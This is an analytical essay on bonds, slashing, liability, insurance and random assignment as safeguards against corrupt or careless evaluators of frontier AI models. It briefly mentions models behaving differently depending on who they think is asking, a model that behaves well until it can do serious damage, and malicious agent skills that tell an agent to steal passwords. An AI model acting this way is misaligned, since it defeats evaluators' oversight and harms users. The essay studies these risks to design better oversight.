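Few other faults leave evidence this good. Eigen Labs, which built a large restaking platform, discusses some harder cases in a whitepaper on its EIGEN token. If a service reports the price of a bitcoin as one dollar, any two reasonable observers would agree that it is wrong, but a blockchain cannot look up the price. Some faults are visible only to the victim. If the people guarding a secret conspire to leak it, the owner may find out but be unable to prove it to anyone else.

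Proving that a safety verdict is false can be harder than proving that a bitcoin price is false, because two reasonable experts may read the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe. An accuser therefore has a better chance of proving a narrower claim about what the evaluator did.

### Four accusations against an evaluator

The table compares four accusations. The times are rough estimates and assume that someone kept the evidence.

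| Accusation | Evidence needed | Who could prove it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator did not run the tests it reported | A complete record of requests to the model | Anyone with access to the record | Days |
| It misreported the results | The model's original outputs | Anyone who can compare them with the report | Days or weeks |
| It tested carelessly | The test plan and an agreed standard of care | Experts in the field | Months |
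| The model later caused harm | The incident and its causes | Accident investigators | Years, if ever |

Suppose an evaluator reports 10,000 trials, but the server that ran the model recorded only 400. The server's log would be evidence of a false report, but the server usually belongs to the developer, which is unlikely to hand over evidence against an evaluator it has bribed. The evaluator could also say that it ran the other trials on a different machine. A rule that only counts logged trials would remove this excuse, because the missing entries would themselves be a breach.

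Misreporting is easy to prove if the evaluator has contradicted itself in writing. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a slashing scheme for supply chains based on such contradictions. Companies sign every claim they make about a shipment, and anyone who finds two claims that cannot both be true can submit the pair. If the same company signed both claims, for example that a batch came from Europe and that it came from North America, the software takes its stake. If different companies signed them, the pair doesn't show which company is wrong, so the case goes to human adjudicators.

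An evaluator that signed raw results containing 12 dangerous answers, and then signed a report that found none, would be caught in the same way. But if the evaluator's files show that the model refused a prompt and the developer's server shows a dangerous answer, somebody has to work out whose record is false. Cochinescu also acknowledges that a party that lies consistently will never be caught. An evaluator could invent the raw results along with the report, and only an independent copy of the model's outputs would expose the lie.

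Proving carelessness requires a standard to compare the work with. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000. An evaluator that tries 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, and one that tries 30,000 has about a 95% chance. It is hard to call the evaluator that stopped at 1,000 careless unless a rule or settled practice required more prompts.

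None of these accusations proves bribery. Proof would require bank records, messages or a witness, and probably an investigator with the power to demand them.

### Why harm does not prove fault

Harm is the easiest of the four to notice, but it is the weakest evidence that the evaluator was careless or corrupt. Suppose evaluators issue 1,000 certificates, 900 after careful work and 100 after careless or corrupt work. If 2% of the careful certificates and 20% of the others are false, careful evaluators issue 18 false certificates and the rest issue 20. If half of the falsely certified models in each group go on to cause visible harm, there are 19 accidents, nine of them involving models that careful evaluators approved. If evaluators lost their bond after every accident, almost half of the forfeited bonds would come from careful evaluators.

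The real proportion could be higher, because a model can meet the standard and still do harm. Safety standards allow some risk, and a customer may have switched off a safeguard or changed the model. Before considering fault, investigators would have to show that the certified version caused the harm and that the certificate covered that danger.

A clean record proves just as little. Of the 100 careless or corrupt certificates, 80 happened to be true, and another ten covered unsafe models that never caused visible harm. An evaluator that sold all 100 verdicts would therefore appear to have been right 90 times. This problem is worst for catastrophic risks. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of causing none in ten years.

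A bond that is forfeited when harm occurs thus penalizes few corrupt evaluators and some honest ones. Three recent AI systems try to judge the work itself, and each makes money depend on the result.

### EigenAI runs the computation again

EigenAI, a service from EigenLabs, runs language models for customers who want proof that the operator used the promised model and the right inputs. Running the same request again may not settle this, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change a word.

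*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) removes this variation by fixing the type of chip, the software versions, the order of the arithmetic and the seed for random choices. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of each request and answer, with a signed receipt that contains a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. For a set period, anyone can challenge the answer. If someone does, a committee drawn in proportion to stake decrypts the request inside secure hardware, runs it again and compares the two answers byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds of the committee confirm a match, the operator loses its stake.

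In 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 chips, every output matched, and the controls slowed the model by about 2%. Outputs from an H100 never matched those from an older A100 because the two chips round numbers differently. Verifiers therefore need the same hardware as the operator. Faulty memory also changed some outputs during development, until the engineers switched on error correction. Without it, an honest operator could have lost its stake because of a bad memory chip.

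One honest verifier is enough to detect a wrong answer, but the penalty depends on a committee vote. Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the verifiers' stake. Under their rule, slightly more than a third of the committee could make an honest operator lose its stake just by voting against it. They also assume, like Becker and Stigler, that a cheat who gets caught loses the profit from cheating, so their formula underestimates the bond needed for an evaluator that could keep its bribe.

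If a frontier developer served its model this way during an evaluation, a second evaluator could prove which prompts the first one had run and what the model had answered. That would settle most accusations about missing tests and altered results. It would not show whether the prompts were any good, or whether an ambiguous answer was dangerous.

Rerunning a model also requires its weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers guard these closely, so the second run would probably have to take place on their machines. EigenAI's guarantee does not yet cover calls to outside tools, which an evaluator needs to test whether a model can break into a computer system. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed records of these calls.

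### TRUST punishes disagreement

A rerun can't settle whether a model's reasoning was sound, so *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) asks groups of reviewers instead. The system breaks a model's written reasoning into small segments and sends each one to software, language models or human experts. Reviewers submit a hash of their vote before anyone reveals a vote, so they can't copy each other. An expanded version of *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) approves a segment if reviewers with about two thirds of the stake vote for it.

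TRUST counts a vote as incorrect if it disagrees with the consensus. A human reviewer who votes incorrectly may be slashed, which means losing money, and the risk is greater for reviewers with poor reputations. In the main numerical example, a correct vote earns 6 and a slashed vote costs 8. If each incorrect vote has a 50% chance of being slashed, a reviewer who votes incorrectly 30% of the time earns an average of 3 per segment, while one who always votes incorrectly loses an average of 4.

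These figures depend on the consensus being right, and even then the payments reward laziness. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of reasoning segments are correct. At 80%, a reviewer who approves everything unread would earn 4 per segment, more than the honest reviewer. To catch such reviewers, Huang and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying difficulty. This is the part of TRUST that applies best to frontier models, because whoever planted the error knows the right answer without consulting the majority.

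In one test on 200 samples of reasoning, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for an ordinary majority vote among language models. When the researchers reversed 20% of the votes, the scores fell to 63.4% and 61.4% respectively. In another test, TRUST's consensus was right only 34.1% of the time, while the best single model was right 60.9% of the time, so in more than a quarter of all cases that model must have been right when the consensus was wrong. The model heavily favoured reasoning it had written itself, which may have inflated its score, but a rule against disagreeing with the consensus would still have penalised it for many correct votes.

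Panels of people are no safer at the error rates that TRUST assumes. Huang and colleagues consider five human reviewers, at least four of whom must be right. Each reviewer has a 10% chance of being malicious, and honest reviewers are wrong 30% of the time. The paper reports an 84.7% chance of a correct result, but its formula gives about 39%. The formula also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

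### The evaluator who is right and alone

Slashing frontier evaluators' bonds for disagreement could be worse than not slashing at all. Suppose A, B and C each post $10 million and test the same model for biological risk, and any evaluator that disagrees with the majority loses its bond. A and B run the standard tests, find nothing and approve the model. C tries an unusual method and gets the model to produce dangerous instructions. C then loses its $10 million because it disagreed with A and B, even though its finding was correct.

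C can anticipate this. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that A and B will both approve and a 20% chance that both will refuse, refusing costs it $8 million on average, while approving costs only $2 million. So C approves, and the developer gets a unanimous false certificate without bribing anyone. This is most likely to happen when A and B share a blind spot, which is when the panel most needs C to dissent.

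The consensus rule also makes bribery cheaper. If the developer bribes A and B, they become the majority, so their bonds are safe and only the honest evaluator loses money. The bonds therefore add nothing to the price of a bribe, whereas with outside evidence and an even chance of exposure, A and B would each have wanted more than $5 million to cover the risk to their bonds.

Eigen Labs calls this problem the tyranny of the majority. A regulator could still investigate when evaluators disagree, as long as nobody lost a bond until the investigation found who was right.

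### SIGIL can reverse the verdict later

SIGIL, the system described in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a bond on a certificate. It checks skills, which are packages of instructions and software that an AI agent can load to do a new task. A malicious skill might tell the agent to steal passwords. At least five reviewers must deposit money and vote on each skill. Each vote is weighted by the reviewer's reputation, and the skill passes if at least 60% of the weight is in favour.

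If somebody later brings evidence that an approved skill is malicious, the skill is reviewed again. If the new review reverses the verdict, everyone who approved the skill loses a fixed sum. The person who brought the evidence gets 30% of this money, the reviewers who voted against the skill share 40%, and the scheme's treasury keeps the rest. If the new review confirms the verdict, the person who brought the evidence pays for the review.

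SIGIL also slashes dissenters as soon as the original vote closes. Suppose the normal reward is 1, the penalty is 2, and three of five equally weighted reviewers approve a malicious skill. The two dissenters immediately lose 2 each. If the decision is later reversed, the three approvers lose 2 each and the dissenters share 40% of that 6. Each dissenter gets back 1.2 and ends up 0.8 behind despite having been right. Shen and colleagues admit that dissenters may not recover all their money, and add a bonus to the dissenters' reputation.

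A lone dissenter would recover 3.2 only after a reversal. Leaving aside fees and reputation, a reviewer who expects the other four to approve does better by refusing only if it thinks the chance of a reversal is above about 58%. Dropping the immediate penalty would make refusing much easier.

Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL on 1,079 real skills, of which 779 were malicious. SIGIL's committee was right 97.6% of the time and missed 1.5% of the malicious skills. But the committee consisted of six automated checking methods with one vote each, rather than reviewers with their own money at stake. Automated scanners had also helped select and label the malicious skills, which may have made the test easier.

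The evidence on corruption comes from theory and simulation. In a simulation of 600 votes, honest reviewers' balances grew from 100 to about 189, while those of reviewers who usually voted wrongly fell to zero. The proof that honesty pays assumes that all other reviewers are honest and that no bribe is larger than the penalty. It therefore doesn't cover the main danger for frontier AI, which is that a bribe could exceed the penalty because a false certificate could be worth a billion dollars or more.

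A later review carries over well to frontier models, because it looks for new evidence instead of trusting the original majority. It would take much more work, however. A reviewer can read a skill's files and run its code fairly easily, whereas a second evaluation of a frontier model might take months of privileged access. Testing methods also improve, so a reversal after two years may only mean that evaluators can now find a flaw that nobody could have found before. SIGIL would slash the approvers anyway, so a certification scheme that copied it would need a separate finding that they had been corrupt or careless before slashing them.

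SIGIL also ties each approval to one exact version of a skill, identified by its hash. In tests of 250 alterations to approved skills, the software that loads skills blocked every altered copy. A safety certificate could likewise include the hash of the model's weights, so that nobody could quietly substitute another version.

### Who decides on forfeiture

Except where software can check the evidence, somebody has to judge it. The table compares four candidates.

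| Judge | Access to confidential evidence | Likely speed | How someone might influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Can order people to produce it | Years | Outspend the other side or delay the case |
| Regulator | Can inspect, if the law allows | Months | Apply political pressure or offer officials jobs |
| Expert panel | Only what the rules provide | Weeks or months | Offer the experts future work or access |
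| Token vote | Very little, unless it becomes public | Days | Buy tokens or bribe voters |

In a token vote, holders of a particular digital currency decide the question, and larger holders usually get more votes. The Ethereum Blog's *subjectivity exploitability tradeoff* (2015) warns that one such design, SchellingCoin, is vulnerable to the P + epsilon attack, which costs the briber nothing if it works. Anyone who controls a majority of the votes can also dictate the result.

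Eigen Labs explains that if most of a blockchain's validators approve an invalid block, users can, as a last resort, abandon that version of the ledger and follow the honest minority's. This works because users can check for themselves whether a block is valid. But the public cannot check a safety verdict when the evidence is confidential, so it would not know which evaluators to believe.

Whoever judges whether a certificate was false is another party the developer can corrupt. Suppose evaluator B has posted a $50 million bond and has a 50% chance of being exposed if it gives a false approval, so it would normally want a bribe of more than $25 million. A panel of five experts decides by majority vote whether B forfeits the bond, and three of them would clear B for bribes of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. If investigators expose B, it can pay those three experts $6 million and keep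 its $50 million. B's expected loss from a false approval falls to $3 million, so it would accept any bribe above that amount.

In general, a bond deters bribery only up to the value of the bond or the price of corrupting the judge, whichever is smaller. If a judge would sell a ruling for $100 million, a $3.3 billion bond deters bribery no better than a $100 million one.

A corrupt judge can also punish honest evaluators. Eigen Labs notes that a malicious committee could slash honest workers' deposits. A developer might ruin an evaluator that kept refusing to certify its models by getting a corrupt judge to rule that an old certificate the evaluator had issued to another company was false. The threat alone might make the evaluator more lenient next time.

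It would probably be best for a regulator to rule on forfeiture, with an appeal to the courts. Both can obtain confidential evidence, and bribing an official or a judge is a serious crime. Experts would be more useful as witnesses than as the people who decide disputes, since the field is small and many may want to work with the developers. If a panel has to decide, the regulator could draw its members by lot from a large pool after each dispute begins, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. Whoever decides should publish their reasons, so that a ruling that ignores the evidence is easier to spot.

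The rules also need to be clear, and Eigen Labs points out that people agree more easily on whether someone has broken a rule if they settled its wording beforehand. For example, a certificate could state that the model gives dangerous answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts in a sealed collection. A judge could test that claim much more easily than a claim that the model is safe.

### Records that would make more faults provable

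Much of the evidence will exist only if somebody arranges to keep it before the evaluation begins. The most useful step would be to send every test through a logging system that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls. The system would sign each prompt and answer and immediately publish a hash of the record. The contents could stay confidential, but a record changed later would no longer match its published hash, a safeguard that DigiNotar's logs lacked.

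With a complete log, a judge could quickly establish which tests the evaluator ran and whether it reported them accurately. The log should also record what the developer gave the evaluator and when, so that an evaluator could show that the developer had withheld the decisive evidence. A survey of advance promises about Ethereum transactions, also titled *SoK*, recommends a similar record because without one a participant can lose its stake for breaking a promise it never received.

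The developer should also preserve the model, since nobody can repeat an old test without the old version. It should keep the certified weights, and the instructions, filters and tools used with them, for as long as the bond is on deposit, perhaps three years. The hash on the certificate would show whether a copy was genuine. Keeping the copy on the developer's own premises would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer might then delete it to protect a corrupt evaluator. The developer should therefore lose a deposit of its own if the copy disappears.

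Random re-testing, like the repeat readings in Gujarat, would then make the records useful. For an AI model without EigenAI's controls, a re-tester would compare rates of dangerous answers instead of exact outputs. Suppose an evaluator reported that the model gave dangerous answers to 2% of 1,000 prompts. If a second evaluator gets 8% on another 1,000 prompts from the same collection, chance is not a plausible explanation. If the second evaluator gets 3%, the difference is only weak evidence that the first report was false, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

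A large gap between the evaluators' results would not prove dishonesty. According to Krywko, Transluce found in August 2026 that models behave slightly differently depending on who they think is asking. Two honest evaluators could therefore get different results. The log would help because the judge could use it to check whether the first evaluator had accurately reported the answers it got.

More checkers would raise the chance of exposure. By Cochinescu's formula, if ten independent observers each have a 20% chance of noticing a contradiction, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will notice it, provided they do not all rely on the same incomplete log.

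These measures would make it risky to skip tests or falsify results, so a corrupt evaluator would look for a safer way to help its client. It could choose tests that it expected the model to pass, run them and report the results truthfully, leaving no sign of wrongdoing in the log.

To prevent this, somebody else has to choose at least some of the tests. A regulator could set a minimum number of prompts for each danger and draw them at random from a secret collection after the developer hands over the final weights. Leaving out a required test would then be a provable breach, and the developer could not train the model on the questions in advance.

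But a regulator can require only the tests it has thought of, and a short list may miss the real danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. So evaluators still need time and access to run tests of their own choosing. They can forfeit a bond for lying about those tests, but there will rarely be proof that they deliberately chose easy ones.

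## Insurance, legal liability and assigned evaluators

Some alternatives to a bond would work even if nobody could prove that an evaluator had deliberately chosen easy tests. A liability insurer pays when its client is liable for harm, whatever the evaluator did. If a public body assigns the evaluators, they have less reason to please the developer. But the oldest alternative, a lawsuit against the evaluator, usually requires as much proof of fault as forfeiting a bond does.

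### When several parties share the blame

The Law Commission of Ontario explains the two main rules for dividing a loss with an example in which a court finds one defendant 40% responsible, another 35% and a third 25%. Suppose the loss is $100 million. Under proportionate liability, they owe $40 million, $35 million and $25 million, and if one is bankrupt, the victim goes without that share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $100 million from any one defendant, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. If the victim collects from the first defendant and the second is bankrupt, the first recovers only $25 million from the third and ends up paying $75 million.

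Joint and several liability is the closest legal equivalent of collective forfeiture, because it can make one evaluator pay for another's wrongdoing. But a court must first find each defendant at fault, so an evaluator that had done its work well would owe nothing, whereas under collective forfeiture it would lose its bond. Proportionate liability is closer to a bond that only the evaluator at fault can lose.

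Neither rule ties up money in advance, which is an advantage over bonds. But an evaluator can't pay more than it owns. If a small nonprofit and a large consulting firm shared the blame for a false certificate, joint and several liability would mostly make the consulting firm insure the nonprofit. Plaintiffs also tend to sue only after someone has suffered a loss, while an evaluator could forfeit a bond as soon as investigators exposed the false certificate.

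### The American reform of 1995

The U.S. *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* combined the two rules for cases about misleading investors. A defendant that knowingly broke the law remains liable for the whole loss. Other defendants, even reckless ones, owe only their own share, plus a limited contribution if another defendant cannot pay.

Suppose the same rule applied to evaluators A, B and C after a $100 million loss. A had sold its approval, B and C had been careless, and a court held them 60%, 30% and 10% responsible. A would owe the full $100 million but has only $5 million. B and C would have to increase their payments by up to half, so B would pay $45 million instead of $30 million, and C $15 million instead of $10 million. The victims would recover $65 million. As an exception, the Act lets people of modest means who lost a large part of their wealth collect the whole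 shortfall from any defendant.

A certification scheme could copy this distinction by taking an evaluator's whole bond for corruption and a smaller part for carelessness. But a corrupt evaluator would then try to appear merely careless. Suppose B has posted a $50 million bond and would lose $10 million of it for carelessness. If a tribunal could prove bribery 10% of the time and carelessness another 40%, B's expected loss from selling its approval would be $9 million. If B would lose the whole bond on either finding, its expected loss would be $25 million.

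Researchers have used the Act to test whether auditors become more lenient when they have less to fear from lawsuits. Lee and Mande (2003), in *The Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, studied 2,600 companies in the three years before and after the Act. Clients of the six largest accounting firms began to make more discretionary adjustments that raised reported profit, while clients of smaller firms did not. This fits the theory, because the large firms had the biggest clients and the most money to lose in court.

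*The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) examines 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After the Act, auditors were less likely to have warned that such a company might not survive.

The Act applied to everyone at once, so something else could have caused these changes. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2011), in *Litigation Risk and Abnormal Accruals*, addressed this by estimating the risk that each client would involve its auditor in a lawsuit. Auditors let clients inflate profits less where that risk was high. The Act reduced the risk, and that reduction led to the increase in inflated profits.

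A comparison between states supports the same conclusion. California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995 made it much harder for outsiders to sue auditors for negligence. According to *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013), auditors then became less likely to issue warnings about companies in those states, relative to companies elsewhere.

The evidence that auditors respond to expected penalties is therefore fairly good. It does not show whether joint liability works better than proportionate liability, because the Act changed other rules too. For example, it required investors to set out facts strongly suggesting an intent to deceive before a case could proceed. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) describes a company that reported a profit to American regulators and a loss to Chinese ones. A court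 still found that investors had not adequately alleged that its auditor had the required state of mind. Honigsberg and colleagues also found that lawsuits against auditors later declined by more than better auditing could explain, partly because a 2011 Supreme Court ruling narrowed who could be liable for a misleading statement.

Heavier liability also has drawbacks. In a Canadian survey that the Law Commission of Ontario cites, 64% of respondents said they were being deterred from taking on assurance work, which includes audits. The profession was lobbying for lower liability at the time, so the figure may be too high. But liability could also deter AI evaluators, and there are far fewer of them than auditors. Pritchard argues that less liability in some areas might make financial statements more accurate, because massive liability can undermine regulation and reputation, which also keep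 auditors honest.

### Arthur Andersen had $9 billion to lose

Reputation failed as a safeguard at Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, which audited the energy company Enron. Knowledge at Wharton reports a talk by law professor John Coffee, who said courts and investors had long assumed that no auditor would risk its reputation for a single client. Andersen had 2,300 audit clients and $9 billion in annual revenue, of which Enron paid about $100 million. On those figures, going easy on Enron to keep its fees made financial sense only if the chance of losing the rest of Andersen's revenue was below about 1.1%.

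Enron collapsed in late 2001. Prosecutors charged its auditor, Andersen, with obstructing justice by destroying documents, and Andersen's clients left. Greenhouse reports in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* that the firm's American workforce shrank from 28,000 to about 200.

Coffee's explanation fits the bond formula. During the 1990s, court rulings and legislation made auditors less likely to be held liable for going along with a client, while the rewards for doing so grew. By 2000, a typical large public company paid its auditor three times as much for consulting as for auditing. The people who dealt with Enron also bore little of the eventual loss, which fell mostly on colleagues who had never worked for the company. A bond that an organisation posts for its staff has the same weakness.

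Andersen's case also shows that nobody controls how large a reputational penalty becomes. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction because the jury instructions had not required proof that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had collapsed, and no court could give it back its 2,300 clients. A tribunal could instead hold a bond until the last appeal and return it if the evaluator won.

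Andersen's collapse left four very large accounting firms. Boone and colleagues note that several groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, later called for lower auditor liability, amid concern that losing another firm would shake investors' confidence. Frontier evaluators could be as hard to replace as these firms or Comodo.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

Insurance puts a different party's money at risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, argued for it in his July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. Under his proposal, the government would require developers to carry liability insurance, and insurers would take over verifying safety. Insurers would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose clients if they charged too much. They could hire evaluators themselves, keep monitoring developers and make continued cover depend on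 fixing problems. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge which models were safe.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, which needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down.

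This would reverse the evaluator's incentive, because to get more work it would have to please an insurer that loses money on lenient reports. The Law Commission of Ontario describes a similar proposal for accounting, called financial statement insurance, in which the insurer engages the auditor. The insurer would also decide how many evaluators to hire, adding a second when the extra accuracy was worth the cost. Victims could receive money without anyone proving that an evaluator was corrupt, although a court might still have to decide whether the developer was liable.

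Insurance could also make a false report much less valuable. If a bribed evaluator persuaded the insurer to cut a developer's premium from $60 million to $20 million, the developer would gain $40 million. With a 50% chance of forfeiture, a bond of just over $80 million would deter that bribe, compared with $3.3 billion when a refusal to certify would delay a release by 90 days. But if an honest report would lead every insurer to refuse cover, the developer could not release the model, and a false report would again be worth $1.7 billion.

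However, a premium does not bar a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A developer that expected to earn $1.7 billion from an early release would willingly pay $60 million to insure the model.

Insurance can also make developers less careful, because someone else pays for part of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh this problem. Insurance has had this effect in some cases but not in others. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the paper does not present insurance as a solution to every problem.

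Insurers also need access to the developer's systems. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the safety controls their clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. Having money at risk gives insurers a reason to inspect a developer's systems, but they may get no more access than today's evaluators have.

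### Losses too large or too closely linked

Insurance works least well for the worst disasters, because the insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected harm is about $1 billion, but the insurer expects to pay only $6 million. A safeguard that halved the chance of the larger disaster would prevent $500 million in expected harm but reduce the insurer's expected payments by only $500,000.

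Weil accepts this limit and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could pay. For such risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of any risk the premium doesn't reflect. Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, would prevent many catastrophes too. That is plausible for a stolen model but less convincing for one that behaves well until it can do serious damage, since it might generate no ordinary claims.

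Linked losses are another problem. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that one small flaw in a model can affect many decisions. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the total exceeds $50 million about once in 1,900 years. If all the clients use the same model and would be affected by the same flaw, there is a 1% chance each year of $1 billion in claims. The expected annual loss is $10 million in both cases, but an insurer with $50 million to pay claims would probably survive for centuries in the first case and go bankrupt within a century or so in the second.

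Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Weil points out that Munich Re, by contrast, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

Trout would focus the requirement on catastrophes, leaving routine harms to ordinary liability and market pressure. The few largest developers would all be covered by a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by those developers together. No developer could then shop around for a lenient insurer or set up its own. Weil also suggests that if any frontier developer causes a catastrophe, all of them should share the cost, as American nuclear operators must after an accident at any reactor. The Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argue that shared liability would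 give companies a reason to monitor one another and share safety technology.

This is collective forfeiture among developers. One advantage over the version for evaluators is that developers have much more money to lose. But it would also give developers the same reason as evaluators to conceal a flaw that one of them found in another's model after release.

Catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes for AI, could supply more capital. Investors would deposit money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer and lose the deposit if a defined catastrophe occurred. This is the alternative most like an evaluator's bond, except that nobody has to prove fault.

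No pool of money can compensate people for an irreversible catastrophe, and Trout (2024) points out that even governments could not pay for harm on an existential scale. A penalty for creating such risks therefore has to come before the disaster. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. An evaluator can also lose its bond before anyone is hurt.

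### Evaluators the developer does not choose

A public body could take the choice of evaluator away from developers without involving insurers. It would keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk and collect a levy from every frontier developer. When a model was ready for evaluation, the body would draw evaluators at random and pay them a fixed fee from the levy. A developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but could not otherwise refuse one. The body would also have other evaluators repeat some of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment.

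Suppose four of ten qualified evaluators would honestly but wrongly approve an unsafe model because their tests are lenient, and certification requires approval from all three evaluators assigned to the model. A developer that can choose its evaluators will hire three of those four and get its certificate. If the evaluators are drawn at random, the chance that all three are lenient is one in 30. But the developer must not be able to withdraw and try again, because ten attempts would raise its chance to about 29%.

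Random assignment needs neither a deposit nor proof of fault, and it protects against lenient tests, which bonds mostly don't do. It also removes an evaluator's hope that the developer will hire it again. It protects less against outright bribery, because the developer learns which evaluators the body has drawn and can offer them bribes. An evaluator could also still hope for a job at the developer.

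The cost would be considerable, but much lower than for large bonds. If a full evaluation cost $10 million, and each developer released three models a year with three evaluators fully testing each model, each developer would pay $90 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work would add $18 million. The total of $108 million is about 0.16% of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue and roughly half the net yearly cost of a single $3.3 billion bond.

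Scarce expertise is a harder problem. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warned that demand for AI audits far exceeded the supply of qualified people, and that bodies competing to train and certify auditors might lower their standards. If only two organisations can properly test for biological risks, drawing one at random gives little protection, because a developer can cultivate good relations with both. Adding unqualified evaluators to make the draw look more random would be worse. The fund would probably have to pay to train evaluators and to keep some available between assignments.

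Developers might also try to capture the assigning body. In the earlier example of ten licensed evaluators, bribing the cheapest three cost $10 million and bribing a random three cost about $70 million on average. Rigging the draw would therefore be worth up to about $60 million to a developer that planned to bribe the panel. A lottery that anyone can check would prevent rigging, but developers could still lobby to get lenient evaluators onto the list or to cut the fund's budget.

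Some proposals go further and drop the panel. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that these include a single independent testing organisation and a government body that approves systems before release. Under either, a developer could not choose its evaluator, but it would need to corrupt only one institution.

### Withdrawing a licence

A regulator that licenses evaluators can also revoke a licence, which threatens the evaluator's future income without requiring a deposit. If a licence earns an evaluator $2 million a year more than its people could earn elsewhere, and would last another ten years, losing it costs the evaluator $20 million. If the evaluator has an even chance of being caught, that deters bribes of up to $10 million.

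Weil doubts that governments could use this power well. To recognise an evaluator that passes models too easily, a public body needs enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. Weil argues that a government with such a body would have much less reason to outsource verification. The objection is strong, but it applies less to plain breaches such as inventing test results, which an agency could identify from good records. The same objection would apply equally to a regulator that ruled on bonds.

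With several evaluators, the regulator can remove just those at fault, but that may leave too few to do the work. The regulator could start with lesser sanctions, such as a six-month ban on new evaluations or the loss of a licence for one kind of risk. It should also order new evaluations of the other models the offender approved, since their certificates may also be false.

Licensing individuals would also make it possible to ban the people responsible for selling a verdict, wherever they work next. Greenhouse notes that many former Andersen employees went on to work at other accounting and consulting firms. Most had done nothing wrong, but an evaluator that sold a verdict could similarly close and its staff reopen under another name.

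### Publishing every verdict

A certificate that needs two approvals out of three can hide the third evaluator's refusal. If the regulator published all three verdicts with their reasons, a hospital could see the refusal and decide not to buy the model. The certificate would then be worth less to the developer, even though the developer had met the formal requirement.

If A, B and C demand bribes of $5 million, $25 million and $50 million, buying a certificate costs $30 million under the two-out-of-three rule. Buying one without a visible refusal costs $80 million, the same as under unanimity. A rival that bribes A to refuse a safe model can embarrass the developer for $5 million but cannot block the release. Publishing refusals therefore gives some of the protection of unanimity without giving every evaluator a veto. It achieves little if courts and customers treat a divided certificate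 like a unanimous one, or if all the evaluators miss the same flaw.

Dissenters also need protection. The 1995 Act offers a partial model. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act that management and the board have failed to remedy, it must report this to the board. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. If the company doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the Commission, even if it resigns. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it says in that report, and the Commission can fine an auditor that wilfully stays silent.

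A similar rule would protect an evaluator from being sued for reporting a flaw it found after signing a certificate. The evaluator would still need leniency to keep its bond. Random assignment of evaluators would make it harder for the developer to retaliate by refusing access next time.

| Design | Who bears the loss | Who decides | With several evaluators | Weakness of bonds it avoids | Weakness it shares with bonds |
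|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Evaluators at fault, especially the richest | A court | One may pay for the others | Money tied up in advance | Needs proof of fault |
| Proportionate liability | Each evaluator at fault, up to its share | A court | Each pays for its own fault | Money tied up in advance | Needs proof of fault |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer sets the price; courts settle disputed claims | The insurer decides how many to hire | Proof of the evaluator's fault | Too little money for the largest harms |
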